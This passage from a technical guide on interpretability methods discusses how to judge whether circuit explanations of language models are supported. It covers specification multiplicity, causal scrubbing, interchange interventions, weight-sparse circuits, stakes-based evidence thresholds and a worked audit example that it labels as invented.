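Two randomly chosen specifications gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. Fixing the output measure, the most influential of the seven choices, still left 59.4% of pairs with different claims.

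The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, but two random circuits of the median size, 200 connections, would share only about 0.3%. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ so much in size. About a third had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a circuit of 10 can't overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%. About 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes.

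Circuit size also reversed the comparison with random circuits:

| Pairs compared | Claims differ, discovered circuits | Claims differ, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Only circuits of equal size | 27.5% | 42.3% |

Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones are more stable overall than random ones. This advantage comes from circuits with up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits gave more consistent claims. The discovered circuits look less stable when all sizes are pooled, but that comparison includes random circuits with 1,000 or more connections, which touch every head and MLP in the model and so always lead to the same claim.

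Mahale proposes a rule for when such evidence is fit to file with a regulator. The analyst lists every defensible specification and calculates the share that gives the most common claim. The claim is "filable" at tolerance α if that share is at least 1 − α. At the loosest tolerance considered, 20%, none of six versions of the claim reached the required 80%. The closest, which had only two possible values, reached 72.9%.

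Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. But the rule gives every specification the same weight, however poor its circuit. Accuracy ranged from 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones, and 51% is close to chance for a choice between two names. Requiring a minimum faithfulness before counting a specification would show how much the good circuits differ.

### Whether different circuits compute the same thing

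If a model contains many interchangeable routes, different circuits might all describe the same computation. This can lead to what Makou and colleagues call phantom specialisation, where circuits found on different inputs look specialised but work equally well on each other's inputs. In their copying task, only about 1% of the connections specific to one range of word frequencies recurred in all three repeated searches. These connections still gave 81 to 97% as much benefit on other frequencies as on their own.

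They also swapped activations in the full model between prompts with rare and common words. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, and matching the frequency of the donor's words made almost no difference. Their transfer tests distinguished the two rules in the small control models, so this is good evidence that frequency doesn't select a different mechanism in the copying task.

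Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiplicity study weren't interchangeable. Two of them were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but circuits with those accuracies would agree almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

A kappa near zero shows that the circuits succeeded and failed on the same prompts about as often as chance would predict. For the small circuits, this may only mean that they were guessing. The large ones were usually right, so their kappa depends on a few errors, which could fall on prompts where the two names were nearly tied. Correcting for chance also weakens one of Makou and colleagues' results. Their circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts in the four larger models, but circuits with those accuracies would agree on about 79 to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. Their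 case therefore depends on the transfer and swapping tests.

Makou and colleagues mostly kept one search method and changed the words, while Mahale kept the task and changed the method, so both could be right about their own circuits.

To tell whether different circuits implement the same computation, a researcher would have to apply the same tests to circuits that all reproduce the model's behaviour and have similar sizes. Comparing the logit difference on each prompt would be more informative than comparing right and wrong answers. If the circuits implement one computation, their logit differences should rise and fall together, including on prompts the model gets wrong. If they implement different computations, each circuit should fail on the prompts its own structure predicts.

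The comparison also needs a baseline for disagreement caused by the test. Mahale's 7,561 specifications produced 3,218 distinct circuits, which means that many specifications produced the same circuit as another. If results for identical circuits also disagree when the ablation method changes, a low kappa can't show that the mechanisms differ.

Even close agreement would not show whether the model contains several separate routes or the search has found several descriptions of the same route. Makou and colleagues note that only ablating several circuits could distinguish these possibilities. If two circuits are separate routes, removing the connections unique to either one should leave the behaviour mostly intact, but removing both sets should destroy it.

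Mahale has registered a repeat of the multiplicity study on Pythia 160M, one of the models that Makou and colleagues used, but hadn't run it by August 2026. Researchers could then apply Makou and colleagues' transfer tests to the resulting circuits to check whether circuits found with different settings can perform each other's functions.

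## Deciding whether the explanation is supported

After all these checks, a researcher has an effect size, an interval and several controls, and needs a rule for turning them into a verdict. There are four main kinds of rule, and they can disagree about the same result. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference from 2.0 nats to 1.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.24 for the fall, and that only one random head in a hundred does as much:

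| Rule | Standard in this example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | A fall of at least 20% | Fail (10%) |
| Significance against a control | p below 0.05 | Pass (p = 0.01) |
| Smallest effect that matters | Whole interval above 0.10 nats | Pass |
| Agreement with the predicted size | Close to the predicted 0.8 nats | Fail |

### Fixed percentages and significance

A fixed percentage threshold is easy to apply, and a researcher who announces it beforehand can't adjust it to suit the results. But the meaning of a 20% fall depends on which activations replace the originals and on whether other heads compensate for the loss.

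A statistically significant difference from a control shows that an effect is larger than chance or general damage would explain, but the effect may still be small. With 40,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, an average difference of 0.01 nats from the control is four standard errors from zero.

### The smallest effect that matters

A smallest effect of interest is the smallest effect that would change what the researcher concludes or does. The researcher chooses it before seeing the results, then compares the whole confidence interval with it. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.10 nats, there are three possible outcomes:

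| 95% interval for the fall (nats) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.16 to 0.24 | Large enough to matter |
| 0.02 to 0.06 | Real, but too small to matter |
| 0.04 to 0.18 | Unresolved without more prompts |

An equivalence margin, like the one in the MambaVision study, applies the same idea to a difference that should be negligible.

The threshold for an ablation effect should come from the intended use. If an engineer wants to reverse answers that lead by 0.5 nats, an intervention that shifts the logit difference by 0.3 nats is too small. Setting the threshold this way prevents a trivial effect from looking important just because the sample is large, but it doesn't test the mechanism. General damage to the model can push an effect above the threshold, and a backup head can keep a real contribution below it.

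The rule also depends on a well-chosen threshold. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied how system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message, change the activations of 17 language models. In each model, they identified the five layers that the system prompt changed most and the five it changed least. They then ran the model with the system prompt on ten coding questions, patched one set of layers with activations from a run without the prompt, and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. A model passed if patching the most-changed layers altered this share by over 0.01 more than patching the least-changed layers did. Sixteen of the 17 models passed, which Usama and Chang describe as causal validation.

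A change in one answer can determine the result of such a test. If two lines of a ten-line answer turn from prose into code and the other nine answers stay the same, the average share changes by 0.02. The rule also compares absolute values, so a change in either direction counts.

Agreement across models is better evidence than one model passing. If each set of layers were equally likely to have the larger effect, at least 16 of 17 models would pass about once in 7,000 attempts. That figure assumes the models are independent, but six belong to one family and so aren't. The control layers are also the ones where the system prompt changes activations least, so patching them probably changes the model less. A control perturbation of equal size would show whether the most-changed layers matter for any reason other than the size of the change.

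### Agreement with the predicted size

If an explanation predicts how large an effect should be, an effect that is too large counts against it as much as one that is too small. The prediction can come from the model's weights, a separate measurement, or the algorithm the model supposedly follows. In the example at the start of this section, the head's effect was significant but only a quarter of the predicted size. Either the explanation is wrong or something else in the model hides most of the effect.

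This is the most informative of the four rules because it tests the explanation itself. It works only if the researcher calculates the predicted effect before measuring the actual one and decides how close the two have to be. Even then, it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same effect size. For example, a head that raises the right name's logit by 0.5 nats and a head that lowers the wrong name's logit by 0.5 nats have the same effect on the logit difference, so the researcher needs another measurement to tell them apart.

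### Causal scrubbing

*Causal scrubbing* applies this rule to a whole explanation at once. If the explanation is right, swapping activations that it treats as interchangeable should leave the model's performance unchanged.

In its toy example, each input is a list of three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. A further component, C, doesn't matter. To scrub the model on the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output:

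1. D should output "true". Pick a random input on which it should do the same, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On that input, A's check succeeds. Pick another input on which it succeeds, such as (4, 1, 9), and use it to compute A's activation. Only the first number should matter to A, so take the other two from a random input.
3. B's check fails on (8, 0, 4). Compute B's activation in the same way from an input on which it fails, such as (2, 1, 5).
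4. Take C's activation from any input at all.
5. Let D compute its output from this mixture, and record the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is.

The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss. If C in fact carries useful information, or A also depends on the third number, the swaps will destroy that information and the loss will rise. The score is

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

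where L_model is the normal model's loss and L_shuffled is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned between inputs.

The researchers tested this on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Their hypothesis named three heads that pass information to the output. The score was 88% when they added a claim about how two of those heads get their information, 84% when they instead added a claim about the third head, and 72% when they added both. More specific hypotheses are harder to satisfy because they allow more swaps, which here combined activations from up to 51 inputs.

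A high score therefore means little unless we know how much the hypothesis specifies. A hypothesis that allows no swaps scores 100% but explains nothing. For induction in a two-layer model, the researchers' first hypothesis scored 35%. They raised the score to 86%, largely by letting information flow along more routes, so the second hypothesis fits better partly because it rules out less.

In a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, one of its developers said they were confused about what the percentages meant. They would have found it reasonable to call an explanation "basically correct" if it scored 95%, but a lower score could mean anything from a few missing details to an explanation too incomplete to use. The developer proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Another commenter reported that an explanation of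 how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well under similar tests, so low scores aren't inevitable.

A wrong hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't show which one a component detects. If a hypothesis omits components that lower the right answer's score, such as the negative name movers, scrubbing them can raise the score and offset losses from scrubbing other components. Its developers suggest letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis, choosing those that change the score most.

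### Interchange interventions and graded faithfulness

Causal scrubbing mostly makes swaps that should leave the output unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) also uses swaps that should change the output in a specific way. In an interchange intervention, the researcher patches an activation in the network and makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm that supposedly describes it. If the description is correct, both should give the same output.

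Their example is a network that receives two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm computes whether the shapes in each pair match, then whether those two results agree.

In the input triangle, triangle; triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In another input, square, triangle; triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. If the algorithm uses that result for the first pair of the original input, neither pair matches, so the answer becomes "true". If a group of neurons in the network represents whether the first pair matches, patching that group's activations from the second input into the first should also change the network's answer to "true".

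Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. It needs a baseline because many swaps shouldn't change the answer. With three equally likely shapes, a pair matches one time in three, so two random inputs have the same result for the first pair 5/9 of the time. Patching neurons that do nothing would therefore give 56% accuracy in a network that solves the task. Testing only the swaps that should change the answer would lower this baseline to zero.

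Few explanations match a trained network on every swap, so Geiger and colleagues define faithfulness as a matter of degree. The researcher chooses how to compare the network's state with the algorithm's, how often to test each kind of intervention, and how to summarise the results. The explanation counts as an approximate description of the network if the summary passes a cutoff, η.

The theory doesn't supply the cutoff. Geiger and colleagues argue that it depends on what the explanation is used for, and that safety may require a perfect match on some kinds of input but not on others. Suppose the cutoff is 95% and an explanation matches the network on 980 of 1,000 swaps. It passes on average, even if the 20 failures include every test that involves a request for dangerous information.

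### The weight-sparse circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI used several of these tests in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was nonzero. They expected this to produce simpler circuits, since each neuron could connect to only a few others.

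They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes (individual neurons and channels), that could reach a loss of 0.15 nats with every other node fixed at its average over the training data. At that loss, the circuit gives the right token a probability of about 86% (geometric mean). Splitting the probability evenly between two tokens would give a loss of 0.69. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar overall ability.

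The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single quotation marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues claim that their circuits are both sufficient and necessary. They base sufficiency on the 0.15 target, and necessity on the severe damage to the full model's performance when they ablated the circuit's nodes. In the sufficiency test, they also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final logits to improve its loss, so the result doesn't come from ablation alone. They say it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general.

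They also tested predictions based on a circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text. With k open brackets among n tokens, the average is proportional to k/n, so a long nested list should produce the same weak signal as a short flat one. As nested lists got longer, the full model did start to close them with too few brackets, and these errors tracked the strength of the signal. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets.

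This is stronger evidence than the 0.15 target because the mistakes occurred in the full model, where the circuit search couldn't have produced them. It isn't conclusive, since ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which might be difficult for other reasons.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Swapping values that should have the same meaning preserved performance on some tasks but not on others. Preserving performance was "much harder to satisfy" as a requirement when they replaced irrelevant nodes with values from random training text instead of averages. They defend averages by arguing that unusual activations should usually harm a circuit, not help it, and that the necessity test makes it less likely that the model depended on variation the averages removed.

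### Interpretable but possibly unfaithful

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a forum post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the method on two-layer models trained on simple stories. It mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but it also found that the search could produce a circuit for a nonsensical task. The circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence with a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one with a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for a loss below 0.05. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten.

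Other circuits solved a real task differently from the model. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the circuit, where it worked only because the remaining nodes responded just to names. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and female names in the circuit.

The clearest test used sentences with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The circuit search used only sentences in which the names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 found a circuit that reached the target loss of 0.15. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of these circuits almost always chose the wrong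 pronoun, so they had met a fixed threshold by using a rule that the model doesn't follow.

One commenter suggested that in a large network, a search can find a set of nodes to remove so that the resulting errors cancel and leave almost any desired answer. The commenter recommended removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do the most damage, so that the result can't depend on one convenient combination.

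The post's experiments used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The post acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A reply that refers to "our experiments" praised the evidence that nodes change their roles, but reported that mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits than zero ablation in those experiments. The post concludes that the search method is flawed, but not that training sparse models is a mistake. It didn't retest the OpenAI circuits, so it weakens the evidence that they are sufficient without showing that any particular one is wrong.

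Other methods can have the same problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a cross-layer transcoder, another circuit-tracing tool, can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour.

### How the stakes move the bar

The right standard depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that acting on a correct explanation gains B and acting on a wrong one loses C. Acting is worthwhile if the probability that the explanation is correct is above C / (B + C). If a wrong lead wastes one day and a right one saves four, the lead is worth following up when that probability is above 20%. If an engineer would switch off another safeguard because of the explanation, and the harm from a mistake would be 99 times the benefit of the change, the probability has to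 be above 99%.

When the stakes are high, a stricter p-value threshold isn't enough, because it doesn't correct for wrong controls or show whether the result holds on unfamiliar inputs. High-stakes uses also need tests on new kinds of prompt, a search for the worst cases, and a second method with different weaknesses. When the stakes are low, it can be reasonable to act on weaker evidence, but reports should still describe that evidence accurately.

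### Why a failed test usually means "not established"

A failed test covers only one intervention, at one place, on one output measure. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failure as "not established", since the model might use the information through another component or represent it in a way that the intervention can't change. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* similarly notes that interchange interventions can miss a real mechanism if the researcher matches the algorithm to the wrong parts of the network.

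Failing a test should lower confidence in an explanation more when the test detects true effects more often. Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being right, and the test passes wrong explanations 5% of the time. Failing the test lowers that chance to 34% if the test detects half of true effects, and to 5% if it detects 95% of them.

An ablation can refute a claim that predicts how large the effect should be. If the claim is that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by at least 1 nat, and a precise experiment that checks for backup components finds a fall of only 0.1, the claim is wrong as stated. A claim that the head merely contributes something is very hard to refute.

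The researcher also can't keep changing the test until the claim passes, since a false claim would eventually pass by chance. Eftekharizadeh allowed changes to a method only during development and analysed the final test data once.

### An invented audit from claim to verdict

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher notices that head H, in a late layer of a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, attends mostly to the indirect object in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The researcher claims that H copies that name to the output.

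Before ablating anything, the researcher calculates what H adds directly to the logits on 200 prompts. H raises the right name's logit by 0.23 nats and lowers the wrong name's by 0.02, so it adds 0.25 nats to the logit difference. On a prompt with the names' roles swapped, it should subtract 0.25. Patching H from the swapped prompt should therefore lower the logit difference by 0.50 nats, and replacing its output with an average over unrelated names should lower it by 0.25. The researcher decides to count results within 30% of a prediction as agreement, and sets the smallest effect of interest at 0.26 nats.

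The patch lowers the logit difference by 0.40 nats and the average lowers it by 0.22. Both results are consistent with the predictions, and the patch has nearly twice the effect of the average, as expected if the head carries information about the names.

On the patching scale, the logit difference falls from 1.30 to 0.90, which lowers the odds of the right name from 3.7:1 to 2.5:1. This drop of 0.40 nats is 31% of the clean logit difference, but only 15% of the 2.60-nat gap between the clean and swapped prompts. The smallest effect of interest is a tenth of that gap, or 0.26 nats.

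The researcher patches each of the other 143 heads and finds that five have an effect at least as large as H's, so p = 6/144, or 0.042. The researcher then patches H with 99 sign-flipped versions of the same perturbation. These lower the logit difference by 0.06 nats on average and by 0.19 at most, which gives a p-value of 0.01 and a content effect of 0.34 nats.

The real patch lowers the logit difference on 81% of prompts, compared with 58% for the sign-flipped versions. Splitting the prompts by name order, which the researcher had planned to do, explains most of the exceptions:

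| Name order | Predicted fall (nats) | Measured fall (nats) | Sign consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name first | 0.76 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Repeated name second | 0.24 | 0.18 | 66% |

H's direct contribution is smaller when the repeated name comes second, so the copying explanation predicts this difference too.

All the measured effects are still slightly smaller than predicted. Looking for a backup, the researcher finds that a later head, K, contributes 0.09 nats more when H is patched. Holding K at its original value raises H's effect from 0.40 to 0.49 nats, close to the predicted 0.50. Patching K alone lowers the logit difference by 0.15 nats, and patching both heads lowers it by 0.66, which is 0.11 more than the sum of the separate effects. When the researcher patches H and a random head from K's layer instead, the excess averages only 0.01.

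Finally, the researcher fixes every choice and tests 400 new prompts from ten new templates, resampling whole templates to calculate the intervals. When the repeated name comes first, the logit difference falls by 0.57 nats (interval 0.52 to 0.62). The predicted fall for these prompts is 0.72, and the result is within the range that counts as agreement, 0.50 to 0.94. Sign-flipped patches lower the logit difference by 0.07. When the repeated name comes second, the logit difference falls by 0.16 nats (interval 0.10 to 0.22), so the effect is real but smaller than the smallest effect of interest.

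| Claim about H | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Changing its output changes the model's preference | Supported for both name orders |
| The effect is large enough to matter | Supported only when the repeated name comes first |
| The effect depends on what H writes | Supported when the repeated name comes first |
| H copies the name it attends to | Partly supported: the sizes fit, but nobody has redirected its attention |
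| H matters for this task in particular | Not established: nobody has tested other tasks |
| H is the main route for the names | Evidence against: its effect is about a fifth of the gap |

The researcher can claim that patching head H from a prompt with the names' roles swapped lowers the logit difference by about 0.57 nats, mostly because of what H writes. This claim applies to this model and to IOI prompts where the repeated name comes first. The researcher can also say that the result is consistent with H copying the indirect object's name.
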